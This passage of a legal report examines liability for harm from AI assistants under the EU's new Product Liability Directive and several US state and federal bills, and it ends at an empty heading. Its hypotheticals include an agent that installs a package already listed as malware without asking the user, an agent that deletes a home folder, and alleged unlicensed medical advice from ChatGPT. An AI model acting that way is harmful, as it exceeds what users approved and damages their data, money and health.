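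A few courts have been more flexible. The Minnesota judge acknowledged a 1986 Indiana decision that held programmers to the ordinary skill of their trade because they had claimed to have it. That approach would suit AI companies better than malpractice does. A company that sells an assistant as a security expert would have to meet the standard of a competent security specialist, while the maker of a general chatbot would not.

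A professional standard is more likely to apply to someone who uses AI to advise others. A&O Shearman report the Taskforce's view that professionals are likely to be negligent if they use a new AI system without checking that it suits the task, or fail to oversee its output. So if an IT consultant in England copies a command from an AI assistant into a client's server without reading it, the client has a fairly simple claim against the consultant. The consultant could then try to recover the money from the AI company, but would face the same difficulties as the bookkeeper.

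### Medical advice from ChatGPT

Two 2026 suits against OpenAI may test whether the maker of a general assistant owes users a duty of care over its advice. One is the Florida pastor's claim over his pulmonary embolism. According to Law360, ChatGPT allegedly often mixed its medical advice with spiritual guidance. In the other, David Rosenthal, 39, of Washington, alleges that ChatGPT helped him choose medications, told him what doses to take and reassured him when he ignored his doctor, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice*. He says he went into hospital with mental health problems soon after he began consulting it.

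These claims raise the same questions as claims over bad security advice. OpenAI can argue that the statements were not its own, that it warned users about errors, and that nobody should have trusted a chatbot over a doctor. If a court rejects those defences, the bookkeeper's lawyers will cite the ruling.

But the medical claimants have an important advantage because they allege physical harm. The opinion in the Berkman Klein Center's collection applies ordinary tort principles when a professional's carelessness injures a third party, but not when it only costs that person money. The Restatement makes a similar distinction. Section 311, on false information that causes physical harm, does not require the claimant to belong to a limited group or be engaged in business. It can also cover injured people who never received the information, if the supplier should have expected the danger to them.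 The bookkeeper's clients have no equivalent rule for their stolen tax records.

The allegation of unlicensed advice may not help security victims either. States require a licence to practise medicine, so Rosenthal can argue that ChatGPT did something the law reserves for doctors. But anyone may give advice about computer security, so an AI company breaks no licensing law by offering it.

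## The European Union's new Product Liability Directive

Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the maker of defective software must pay for some kinds of harm even if it was careful. A victim who sues over careless advice, by contrast, has to show what the company did wrong. Under the directive, the victim must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. The directive covers products first supplied in the EU from 9 December 2026.

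Under the new directive, software now clearly counts as a product, whether it runs on the user's computer or in the cloud. The text names AI systems and treats their developers as manufacturers. It covers a free chatbot if the company offers it as part of its business, unlike the Indian statute that excludes free services. Bloomberg Law's *EU’s New Rules Clarify AI Liability for Consumer Damages* quotes Barry Scannell, a partner at the Dublin law firm William Fry, who says claimants "no longer need to prove negligence", but the previous directive, from 1985, did not require that either.

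### The date and the national laws

The directive originally applied to products supplied "after 9 December 2026", while the old directive continued to cover those supplied before that day, so neither would have covered an assistant launched on 9 December itself. The European Parliament and Council's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026), published on 7 May, fixed this by changing the wording to "after 8 December 2026".

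Many AI assistants were on sale before then, and the old rules still govern them unless the company makes a "substantial modification", which legally creates a new product. Unless product safety law sets its own test, an update qualifies if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and changes or increases the danger. Giving a chatbot the power to run commands would probably qualify. It is much less clear whether replacing one model with a slightly better one would, so some early cases may begin with an argument about which directive applies.

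Each member state also has to write the rules into its own law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's summer survey, found that only Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had finished. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five (Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain) had made no known public progress.

*Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that on 8 October the German parliament passed the law implementing the directive, and that the official gazette published it on 27 October. The law takes effect on 9 December and is the first comprehensive overhaul of German product liability law since 1989, according to *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026). Austria's consultation on a draft ended on 12 November, but by 4 December the government had not sent a bill to parliament.

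Delay matters because a victim generally can't enforce a directive against a private company. Courts in a country that has missed the deadline must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as that law's wording allows. If that is not enough, the victim may have a claim against the state for failing to act, but this is a slow way to recover a small loss, such as the cost of a laptop.

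### Whom the victim can sue

The tool integrator is the most obvious defendant because it makes the finished product. A company that puts its own brand on somebody else's assistant also counts as the manufacturer.

A model provider can be liable as the maker of a component. Components include digital services that a product needs to work, if the manufacturer builds them in or agrees to their use. A hosted model that writes an assistant's answers seems to qualify. The integrator is then liable for defects in the model as well as its own mistakes. The model provider has a defence if it proves that the integrator's design or instructions caused the defect. That defence would be strong if the assistant ran every command without asking the user, but weak if the model kept inventing package names.

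Add-ons are harder to classify. According to the recitals, the directive's explanatory introduction, a manufacturer does not consent to an add-on merely by making it technically possible to install or by recommending a brand. So a malicious package is probably not a component of the assistant that suggested it, and the victim would have to show that the assistant itself was defective. A company that reviews and approves each add-on in its own marketplace may be treated differently, because it has authorised them.

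If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also sue its importer or its authorised representative in the EU. Some American AI companies serve Europeans through an Irish subsidiary, which might count as an importer. A distributor is liable only if the victim cannot identify any of these parties in the EU and the distributor fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked.

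The same one-month rule covers an online platform only if consumers can buy from traders there and the platform leads an average consumer to believe that it, or a trader under its control, is supplying the product. An app store could meet these conditions. PyPI and npm probably do not, since people download free packages there and can see that strangers published them. A search engine that lists a fake repair guide is even less likely to meet them.

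The directive does not cover free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. This exemption would probably protect the OpenClaw project, particularly if a nonprofit foundation runs it, but not a business that sells OpenClaw as a service. A business that builds a free package into an app it sells is also liable for defects in that package, even if a coding assistant chose it.

### What makes an AI tool defective

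A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect or than the law requires. A security vulnerability can make a product defective. Courts must consider the product's design and instructions, how people will foreseeably use it, its ability to keep learning, and any cybersecurity requirements that affect safety.

By this standard, an agent that installs a package already on public malware lists is probably defective. An assistant that repeats a command that a criminal planted an hour ago, and that no scanner yet recognises, may not be, because few people could reasonably expect it to catch every attack.

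Warnings help the company much less than they helped OpenAI in *Walters*. Under the recitals, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. Foreseeable use also includes misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as a lapse of concentration. This seems to cover a user who approves a command after barely glancing at it, especially if the assistant has already asked for approval twenty times that morning.

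*Next Generation EU Product Liability* (Wagner, 2024) explains that, under the directive, defectiveness no longer depends strictly on a product's state when it left the factory, because manufacturers now keep control afterwards. A company that can still update its software remains responsible for defects that arise later, including a lack of necessary security updates. This firmly supports the argument that courts should judge a hosted model by what its provider could have known on the day of the attack. But, as in the UK, a better product does not by itself make an older one defective.

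One defence is that the most advanced knowledge available could not have revealed the defect while the company controlled the product. According to Reed Smith, Germany keeps this defence and Finland will continue to exclude it. The defence should rarely succeed against a claim over invented package names or prompt injection, since researchers have written about both for years, but it could matter for a completely new kind of attack. An AI company could not defend itself just by showing that its model behaved unexpectedly, because under the recitals a manufacturer is responsible for designing a product that can develop unexpected behaviour.

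### Getting the evidence

Once a claimant has presented enough to make the claim plausible, a court must order the company to disclose relevant evidence, but only what is necessary and proportionate, and with protection for trade secrets. The company may have to compile new documents. Reed Smith calls this a significant change for countries with limited disclosure, and reports that Belgium's government acknowledges it goes beyond its current rules. The company can also ask for evidence, such as the victim's chat history or the infected laptop.

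Courts must also make certain presumptions, which the company can rebut:

- A court presumes that the product was defective if the company withholds evidence it had to disclose, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
- A court presumes that the defect caused the damage if damage of that kind typically follows from such a defect.
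- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court presumes a defect, a causal link or both, provided the claimant shows that what it presumes is likely.

The last of these presumptions will probably matter most in AI cases. The recitals give machine learning as an example of complex technology and say that claimants need not explain how the AI system works. Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that would make this presumption easier to use, although the law firm Reed Smith questions whether the directive allows that.

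The presumption about obvious malfunctions would help less often. The recitals give the example of a glass bottle that explodes. An agent that deletes a user's home folder when asked to sort photographs is fairly similar, but a sensible-looking command that installs malware is not. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) predicts that proving a defect in complex, adaptive AI systems will raise problems of interpretation. Disclosure and presumptions help when facts are missing, but a judge must still decide how much protection from criminals the public can expect.

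### The attacker's crime and the victim's mistakes

The directive greatly weakens the companies' usual defense that a criminal caused the harm. If a defect and a third party's act together caused the damage, the manufacturer's liability is not reduced. The recitals give the example of a third party who exploits a cybersecurity vulnerability. In some American states, by contrast, the victim's award can shrink if a share of the fault is assigned to a thief who is absent from the case.

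The attacker's skill can still matter earlier, when the court decides whether the product was defective. A company could argue that its assistant was as safe as anyone could expect and that an exceptionally clever attack defeated it. If the court agrees, the victim gets nothing, so the rule does not make companies pay for every attack.

The victim's own fault can reduce or eliminate the award. The recitals give the example of a person who negligently failed to install an update. Pasting an unreadable command after Apple's malware alert could plausibly be another. The fault of "any person for whom the injured person is responsible" also counts, but an AI agent is not a person, so its errors shouldn't count against the user in this way. A company could still argue that the user was careless to leave automatic installation on.

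When several companies are liable, their liability is joint and several, so the victim can collect the whole award from any of them. The company that pays can then seek a share from the others under national law.

No contract term can limit the injured person's claim, and national law can't cap it. A cap like Anysphere's would not stop a European consumer from recovering the whole award. But if the integrator pays the consumer, a cap in the model provider's commercial terms could limit what it recovers from the provider and leave it with nearly all of the bill. The directive also expressly lets an integrator waive its right of recourse against a small software supplier, to encourage innovation by such firms.

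### Is a recommendation a product or just information?

These rules are generous to victims, but AI companies can argue that a bad recommendation falls outside them. One recital says that information is not "to be considered a product", and gives media files, e-books and "the mere source code of software" as examples of content that product liability should not cover.

The main precedent is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021). In December 2016, the Austrian newspaper *Kronen-Zeitung* printed a herbal expert's advice to treat rheumatic pain by covering the sore area with grated horseradish for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader left the horseradish on her ankle for about three hours and suffered a toxic skin reaction.

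The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product. It reasoned that the advice was a service and that the printed paper was only its medium. The mistake did not concern how the newspaper itself was presented or used, so it was not one of the newspaper's characteristics. The court added that liability for services needed separate legislation. The European Commission had proposed such a law in 1990, but it never passed. The reader could still bring other claims, such as one based on fault.

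The comparison with an AI assistant is unfavorable to victims. The newspaper gave a reader a wrong instruction and she was hurt when she followed it, much like someone who pastes a bad command from an assistant. MLex's *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU* predicts that AI companies will use *KRONE* to make this comparison. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* also treats "mere information" as a special case.

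There are good reasons to treat an AI assistant differently from the newspaper in *KRONE*. A newspaper is equally safe to handle whatever is printed in it, but an assistant's software exists to produce answers. If the software doesn't check for known malware, the claimant can point to a fault in the software as well as in one sentence of its output. MLex also notes that *KRONE* concerned a product rather than a component, and that a model might count as a related digital service. The directive's example of such a service is live traffic data for a navigation system. Traffic data is information, yet the manufacturer can be liable if it is wrong.

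The exclusion of information also appears only in a recital. The articles, which are binding, list software as a product and do not mention information. Courts can use recitals to interpret the articles but not to contradict them. The Court of Justice will probably have to decide how much weight this recital deserves.

Much should depend on what the AI did. If an agent installed malware by itself, *KRONE* is hardly relevant, because nobody followed advice. If an assistant gave a false help-line number, the newspaper comparison is strong. A command that the user has to paste falls between the two. The maker of a coding assistant would also argue that its suggestions are "mere source code", but it seems better to treat the user's complaint as being about the assistant that produced the code. This resembles the American distinction between an app's design and its content.

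### Which losses count

The list of compensable damage is a bigger obstacle because it is in a binding article. The directive covers only death and personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. Injury includes medically recognised psychological harm. The directive excludes property used exclusively for work and data used even partly for work. The European Parliament and Council say the stricter rule for data is meant to avoid an excessive number of lawsuits.

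Infostealers mostly copy data without destroying or corrupting it. The directive's recitals distinguish the destruction of data from a leak, and add that pure economic loss and breaches of privacy do not by themselves give rise to liability. So a drained bank account, stolen credentials and exposed private messages all appear to fall outside the directive. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes the same gap for companies that sell AI agents under their own brand, which are liable without fault for harm to people but not for lost money.

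The directive can treat the same loss differently depending on whether data was destroyed or copied. Suppose malware deletes the only copy of the key to a person's private cryptocurrency wallet, which held €5,000. The directive covers all material losses that result from the destruction of data, so the owner can probably claim the €5,000. If the malware instead copies the key and the attacker empties the wallet, no data has been destroyed, and the owner probably can't claim anything. The owner could argue that the coins were property, but theft is not obviously "damage" or "destruction", and countries differ on whether cryptocurrency is property at all.

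Ransomware victims have a stronger claim than infostealer victims. Encrypting someone's family photographs makes them unusable, which should count as corruption, so the owner can claim the cost of recovering them. If the owner can restore the files from a backup for free, there is usually no loss to claim. Januschewsky points out that the old €500 deductible for property damage has gone, so even a small recovery bill is worth claiming.

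A person who develops a diagnosed anxiety disorder after an identity theft may also have a claim for therapy and lost income. This route is narrow because ordinary worry and distress are not enough. Strangely, the company could have to pay for the treatment but not for the stolen savings whose loss made it necessary.

### Two victims of the same package

Suppose a teacher and a self-employed bookkeeper in Hamburg use the same AI agent, first sold in January 2027. The teacher asks it to sort her family photographs, and the bookkeeper asks it to convert some clients' invoices. For both jobs, the agent installs the same package without asking, although the package is already on public malware lists. The malware sends their passwords to an attacker, encrypts their files and damages both laptops so badly that they no longer start. Neither woman has a backup.

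The company's argument from *KRONE* is weak because the agent itself ran the installation. The agent also failed to use an available malware list, which is good evidence of a defect. The attacker's crime does not reduce the company's liability. The neighbours have equally good arguments on these points, but their compensable losses differ greatly.

| Loss | Teacher | Bookkeeper |
|---|---|---|
| Money taken from the bank account | €8,000, not covered | €30,000, not covered |
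| Recovering the encrypted files | €1,500, covered | €12,000, not covered |
| Replacing the laptop | €1,000, covered | €1,000, covered only if she also used it privately |
| Recoverable in total | €2,500 of €10,500 | €1,000 of €43,000, or nothing |

If the court finds the teacher 20% at fault for ignoring a security setting, she recovers €2,000. If some of her encrypted files were lesson plans, she cannot claim the cost of recovering them. The bookkeeper can claim for a laptop she used for both work and private life, but not for files she used for both. If she traded through a company, the company could not claim even for the laptop, because only natural persons have rights under the directive.

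Both may have a better claim against their banks for the stolen money. EU payment rules generally require a bank to refund payments that the customer did not authorise, unless the customer was grossly negligent or dishonest. A bank can contract out of some of this protection with business customers, and it may refuse to refund a customer who approved the transfer herself.

The bookkeeper's clients, whose tax records the attacker now has, get nothing under the directive for the leak. They would turn to the GDPR and probably sue her first, as the controller of their data. In a 2023 case about a hack of Bulgaria's tax agency, the Court of Justice held that a successful attack does not by itself prove poor security, but that the controller must prove its precautions were appropriate and is not exempt merely because outsiders carried out the attack. The bookkeeper would have to explain why she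 let an agent install software on a computer that held her clients' tax records.

### The abandoned AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the Commission proposed a second law for claims like these, the AI Liability Directive. It would have made fault-based claims easier to pursue when AI caused harm. It covered businesses as well as individuals, and any kind of loss that national law already compensated.

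The proposed AI Liability Directive would have kept the requirement of fault. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) sets out three conditions under which a court would have presumed causation. The claimant would have had to prove that the defendant had broken a relevant EU or national law, that its negligence was reasonably likely to have influenced the AI's output, and that the output, or the lack of one, led to the damage.

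Under the proposal, the bookkeeper would not have had to prove exactly how a missing malware check led the agent to choose this package, but she would still have needed to identify a legal duty that the company had broken. The proposal also would not have required compensation for a loss that German law otherwise excludes.

According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, the Commission formally withdrew the proposal on 6 October 2025 because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" between the Parliament and the member states' governments. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a Socialist member of the European Parliament, discuss gaps such as the difficulty of assigning responsibility among the companies that supply an AI system. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialists and Greens called for new liability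 rules in a parliamentary debate in October 2026. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gave Europe a full rulebook.

Kokalari's reply does not address compensation. The AI Act regulates how companies develop and supply AI and lets authorities fine them, but a fine does not go to the person whose account was emptied. On the other side, the Green member Kim van Sparrentak compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, for which people hold the manufacturer liable. That comparison is also imprecise, because the new directive already treats AI much like a charger when it injures someone or destroys their belongings. The directive leaves a gap for stolen money, leaked data and business losses, which a charger seldom causes.

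### What national fault law has to cover

Claims for those losses now depend mainly on national negligence and contract law, which the directive leaves in place. Claimants usually have to prove fault without the directive's presumptions and disclosure rules, although a paying customer may be able to claim breach of contract instead.

The results will differ between countries. Germany's main tort rule does not cover purely financial losses, so the bookkeeper would need a contract claim or proof that the company broke a law meant to protect people in her position. Article 1240 of the French Civil Code requires anyone whose fault causes damage to compensate for it, and does not list protected interests. French courts can therefore compensate purely financial losses more readily, if the claimant proves fault and a sufficiently direct causal link. In cross-border tort cases, EU rules normally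 apply the law of the country where the damage occurs. A bookkeeper in Strasbourg, France, might therefore recover a €30,000 loss that a bookkeeper in Kehl, Germany, could not.

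## American statutes and bills that assign responsibility for AI harm

Most American law on who pays for bad AI advice comes from state courts, and legislators have added little. Colorado and California have each passed a statute on responsibility for AI harm, but neither helps the victims of a data leak much. Several bills in Congress and New York would help them more. None appears to have passed as of 6 December 2026, and they are about to lapse, because this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 and New York's two-year legislative session ends on 31 December.

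Suppose an administrator at a small firm that sells tickets online asks an AI assistant how a colleague at home can connect to the customer database. The assistant suggests a setting that accepts connections from anywhere, and the administrator applies it. A criminal copies the records, and customers lose $400,000 to fraud. The firm spends $100,000 on investigators and on notifying customers. One company trained the model and built the assistant, so it is both model provider and tool integrator. A jury puts 60% of the fault on the firm and 40% on the AI company.

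American statutes usually call the AI company the "developer" and the business that uses its product the "deployer".

### Colorado divides fault, but only for discrimination

Section 6-1-1707 of Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* requires courts to allocate fault between developers and deployers "based on their relative fault". The governor approved the act on 14 May 2026, and it applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027.

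The section covers only discrimination claims that arise from a "consequential decision" about a person, such as whether to offer a job, a loan or a home, and an AI system must have materially influenced it. Suppose a landlord's screening software unlawfully rejects a tenant, who wins $50,000. If the software's developer was 70% at fault and the landlord 30%, the developer owes $35,000 and the landlord $15,000. The section does not itself create joint and several liability, so the tenant may lose the $35,000 if the developer is bankrupt. The developer owes nothing under the section if the landlord used the software in a way the developer never intended, marketed or agreed to.

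The act also voids contract terms that make a developer or deployer cover the other's liability for the other's part in the discrimination. A developer can still rely on such a term if the deployer used the system in an unintended way and the developer had supplied the documents the act requires. A similar rule for data breaches could have stopped the model provider in the earlier $2 million example from passing its share to the integrator.

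None of this helps the ticket firm's customers, because opening a database is not a decision about anyone's job, loan or home. The act does not change product liability or other existing claims. Colorado already has several liability for most torts, so the customers could in principle collect $240,000 from the firm and $160,000 from the AI company if they showed that each owed them a duty.

The case for Colorado's approach is that neither company pays for the other's mistakes, and a large developer can't use its standard contract to avoid its share. Opponents have mostly attacked the discrimination rules. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) describes the pressure on the state, including a December 2025 executive order that criticised such laws and a federal lawsuit against Colorado's earlier act. According to the order, such laws might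 push AI models into giving false answers to avoid unequal results. That argument concerns what counts as discrimination and has little bearing on how to divide fault.

### California rules out blaming the AI

California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in force since January 2026, added *Civil Code section 1714.46*. The section applies to harm of any kind and bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law firm Baker Botts traces the reasoning to a 1979 IBM maxim that a computer cannot be accountable, so accountability falls on the people who build and use it.

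The statute bars only that argument. A defendant can still raise any other affirmative defence and offer evidence about causation or foreseeability. Parties can also present evidence that other people or companies were at fault, according to *California AB 316*, a summary by the legislation-tracking service PRIA. Senators amended the bill on 2 September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence remained (California Legislature, 2025). Without that change, companies could reasonably have feared being unable to show what else had caused the harm.

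In the database case, the AI company would lose very little, because its defense would not depend on blaming the AI. It would argue that the administrator changed the setting and should have known better. The firm is also a defendant that "used" AI, so it cannot tell its customers that the assistant acted alone, but it can still blame the company that built the assistant.

AB 316 matters more if an agent opened the database without asking. The AI company could not then defend itself by saying that the agent had made its own decision. It could still argue that nobody could have foreseen that decision, which is nearly the same defence, but foreseeability depends on evidence, so the company would have to address its test results and earlier complaints. A more persuasive criticism of AB 316 may be that it changes little, since an AI system is not a legal person and could not take the blame anyway.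 Air Canada's attempt to blame its chatbot failed without any such statute.

### The AI LEAD Act moves the loss to the developer

The U.S. Congress' *AI LEAD Act* (2025) is a Senate bill that would let people bring product liability claims over AI systems in federal court. Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it in September 2025. Two more senators joined them in March 2026, but PRIA's *S2937* lists no roll-call votes.

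The bill would remove two of the main obstacles in the earlier cases. It defines AI systems as products, so a victim would not have to argue that point from the cases on mushroom encyclopedias and aeronautical charts. It also counts "financial or reputational injury" as harm, whereas California's strict liability and the EU's new directive both exclude most losses from stolen money. A claimant could win by proving careless design, inadequate warnings or a broken express promise about the product. The developer would also be strictly liable for a defective and unreasonably dangerous product, however careful it had been.

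Some of the bill's wording fits hosted software badly. Under the bill, a design is judged "at the time of sale or distribution", and a warning is judged by what the developer should have foreseen when the product left its control. A hosted assistant never leaves the developer's control. The EU directive avoids this problem by also covering defects that arise after release.

A deployer is liable as if it were the developer only if it substantially modifies the product or causes the harm by intentionally misusing it. A substantial modification is a deliberate change that the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated and that alters the product's purpose, function or design. Asking an AI assistant about database settings is an intended use, so it meets neither condition. The ticket firm could therefore ask the court to dismiss it from the federal case, and the court would have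 to agree if the AI company was a party and able to pay.

The bill has no rule that reduces the AI company's liability when the firm was ordinarily negligent. The company could therefore owe the customers the full $400,000, although it would argue that the administrator was the real cause. It might also seek contribution from the firm under state law. The customers could probably also sue the firm for negligence under state law, because the bill overrides state law only where the two conflict.

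If the developer is insolvent, outside the court's jurisdiction or otherwise beyond reach, the deployer may be liable to the same extent as the developer would have been. The deployer can then try to recover the money from the developer, but that right is worth little if the developer is bankrupt. So a small business that used a start-up's assistant as intended could have to pay for harm caused by the start-up's defective design. The definition of "deployer" also includes someone who uses AI for personal purposes.

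The table shows what the customers could collect if they proved their case. For the AI LEAD Act, it leaves out any separate state claims.

| Rule | Both companies can pay | The AI company has no money | The firm has no money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado's general law | $240,000 from the firm, $160,000 from the AI company | $240,000 | $160,000 |
| California's general law | $400,000 from either | $400,000 from the firm | $400,000 from the AI company |
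| AI LEAD Act | $400,000 from the AI company | $400,000 from the firm | $400,000 from the AI company |

The bill would also bar developers from using contracts with deployers, or terms and conditions for other users, to waive rights, forbid a forum or procedure, or "unreasonably" limit liability for harm caused by the product. Any such clause would be unenforceable. A $240 cap on liability for the firm's $100,000 in costs would very likely be unreasonable. A cap equal to a year's fees under a large contract is harder to judge, and the bill gives no test.

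However, the firm could not sue under the bill if it is a company. The bill's headings refer to harm to a "business or consumer", but only individuals, classes of individuals, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General can sue under it. The firm would have to bring a state claim instead. The waiver rule should still help, because it also covers limits on liability under state law.

Supporters argue that the threat of lawsuits would make AI companies more careful. In *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, published by Senator Hawley's office, Durbin predicts that the bill "will force AI companies to develop their products with safety in mind". In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*, the head of the American Association for Justice says that victims should have the same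 access to a jury as they have with other products. Her association represents trial lawyers, who would bring these cases.

Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* objects that the bill would cover lawsuits filed after enactment over earlier harm, which may be unfair to companies that could not have planned for it. The bill's breadth seems a more serious problem. Its definition of an AI system includes any software that makes predictions or recommendations by "algorithmic or computational methods", which could cover an ordinary route planner. Strict liability for purely financial losses from all such software would be a very large change.

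### The RISE Act protects developers when professionals use AI

The U.S. Congress' *RISE Act of 2025* (2025) would move losses in the opposite direction. Republican Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced it in June 2025. The American Institute of Physics' page *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (2025) lists no cosponsors and no action after the bill's introduction.

The bill would give a developer immunity for an AI product's errors when a "learned professional" uses the product to serve a client. In return, the developer must publish a model card and the model specification. The model card describes the product's training data, test results, limitations and safeguards. The specification includes the hidden instructions that shape the product's answers. The developer may redact trade secrets unrelated to safety if it gives written reasons. It must also give professionals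 clear documentation of known limitations and failures.

The immunity does not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct. The developer must also update its documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a new and material kind of failure. If the AI company learned on 1 March that its assistant recommended public database settings, it would have until 31 March to update its documents. If it missed that deadline, it could lose its immunity for later harm caused by the missing update.

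A security engineer would usually not count as a learned professional. The bill requires a licence, certificate or other authorisation from a federal or state authority to practise the profession. States do not license computer consultants, as the courts that rejected "computer malpractice" observed, and private organisations issue well-known security qualifications such as the CISSP. The Office of Senator Lummis' *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025) names engineers alongside doctors and lawyers, and a state-licensed professional engineer who advises on computer security would have a good argument for qualifying, but most people with the job title "security engineer" hold no such licence.

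The ticket firm's administrator fails the test for another reason, because he works for an employer and has no client. The AI company would get no immunity, and state law would divide the loss as before.

The result changes if the firm hires a licensed computer engineer as an outside consultant and the engineer gets the bad setting from the assistant. The AI company would then be immune from the customers' claims as well as the firm's, because the immunity is not limited to claims by the client. The customers could recover only from the engineer and the firm. In a state where a jury can still assign 40% of the fault to an immune company, the customers might never recover the $160,000 that represents the AI company's share.

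Lummis argues that her bill would create predictable standards and encourage safer AI while leaving professionals responsible for their advice. This makes some sense for people who can test what an assistant suggests, and the disclosures could help them do so. But the professional may not be able to detect every error, and the client's customers have no say in which tool the professional uses. Those customers would lose a claim against the company most able to fix the problem, and they would probably never read the disclosures.

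### New York's chatbot bills

The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 5668* (2025) is the closest of these texts to a general rule on bad AI advice. A business could not disclaim liability when its chatbot gives a user wrong or misleading information that causes "financial loss or other demonstrable harm". Telling users that they are talking to a machine would not be enough to avoid liability. The business would avoid it by correcting the information and substantially curing the harm within thirty days of being notified. A business could realistically do this for an overcharged airline passenger, but not after a data leak, because leaked data cannot be recalled.

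The rule covers a chatbot that replaces a human representative or otherwise gives advice as the business's "agent". Air Canada's chatbot clearly fits. A general assistant may not, for much the same reason that the UK Taskforce doubts such an assistant's answers are the developer's own statements. The bill also excludes outside developers that license their technology to the business, so a model provider would be exempt when another company ran the chatbot, but not when it ran its own.

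The ticket firm's customers would get nothing from this bill, because the part on financial loss protects only the chatbot's users. The firm might count as a user, and could then claim its $100,000 in costs and perhaps whatever it had paid its customers, probably reduced for its own 60% share of the fault. The AI company would reply that liability caps still apply, because the bill bans disclaimers and does not mention caps. The bill also does not make clear whether it creates a new claim or only stops companies from disclaiming liability under an existing one.

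PRIA's *Relates to liability for misleading, incorrect, contradictory or harmful information* shows that the bill was back in a Senate committee in January 2026. The argument for it is that a business should be responsible for its chatbot's answers as it would be for an employee's. A business could object that an employee answers a limited set of questions, while a general chatbot will answer almost anything.

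Another New York bill, S7263, has attracted more attention. Its original version barred chatbots from giving substantive advice that only a licensed professional may give, and let people sue (Yolin, *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice*, 2026). The New York State Bar Association's *AI No. 1 Memo in Support S7263 A6545* (2026) backed the bill. An opinion article, Bloomberg Government's *New York’s Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026), objected that courts would have to guess where lawful information ended and unauthorised practice began.

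The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 7263-A* (2025), which senators narrowed in May 2026, would bar a chatbot's operator from knowingly letting it impersonate a licensed professional. The attorney general could seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, but the bill no longer gives victims a right to sue. Two months before the change, its sponsor wrote in *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots* (Gonzalez, 2026) that people should be able to seek damages if a chatbot poses as a doctor or lawyer and gives bad advice. LegiScan's *NY S07263* records the bill's return to the Senate Rules Committee on 5 June. On 5 August Gonzalez introduced the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S10675* (2026), which has the same title and went to the same committee.

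The narrowed bill is almost no use in the database case. Its list of professions includes engineering, so it might apply if the assistant had claimed to be a licensed professional engineer, but it does not prohibit an assistant from giving bad advice without claiming a licence.

### Could Congress override the states?

Two federal drafts from 2026 would set aside some state AI laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes one of them, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June. According to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026), it would override state laws on AI development. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that leading AI companies would face audits twice a year, and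 that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours of its release.

In September, Senate negotiators were working on a different draft. It would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

Supporters of an override want one set of national rules because companies find it expensive to follow different rules in every state. Labour unions and consumer advocates oppose the June draft, and a safety group told Roll Call that it does too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports an October draft by a House Democrat that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers.

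The effect of a federal override of state AI law on liability for a data leak would depend on whether it covered ordinary negligence claims as well as statutes such as AB 316. The Supreme Court has read similar clauses in different ways. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), a man sued an engine maker after a boat's propeller killed his wife. The court held that a federal ban on conflicting state boat-safety laws or regulations did not block his claim. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a patient sued over a heart catheter that had burst. Federal law barred states from adding "requirements" for such devices, and the court held that this word included the duties behind negligence and strict liability claims.

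Congress could avoid the problem by expressly preserving claims for damages. Otherwise, an AI company would argue that a jury verdict against its assistant's design is a state requirement about AI development. If a court agreed, the customers could lose their claim to the AI company's $160,000, unless the new federal duty of care let them sue. They would probably keep their claim against the ticket firm, because its duty to protect their records does not depend on any rule about AI.

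## How mock jurors divided fault between an AI system, its deployer and its user

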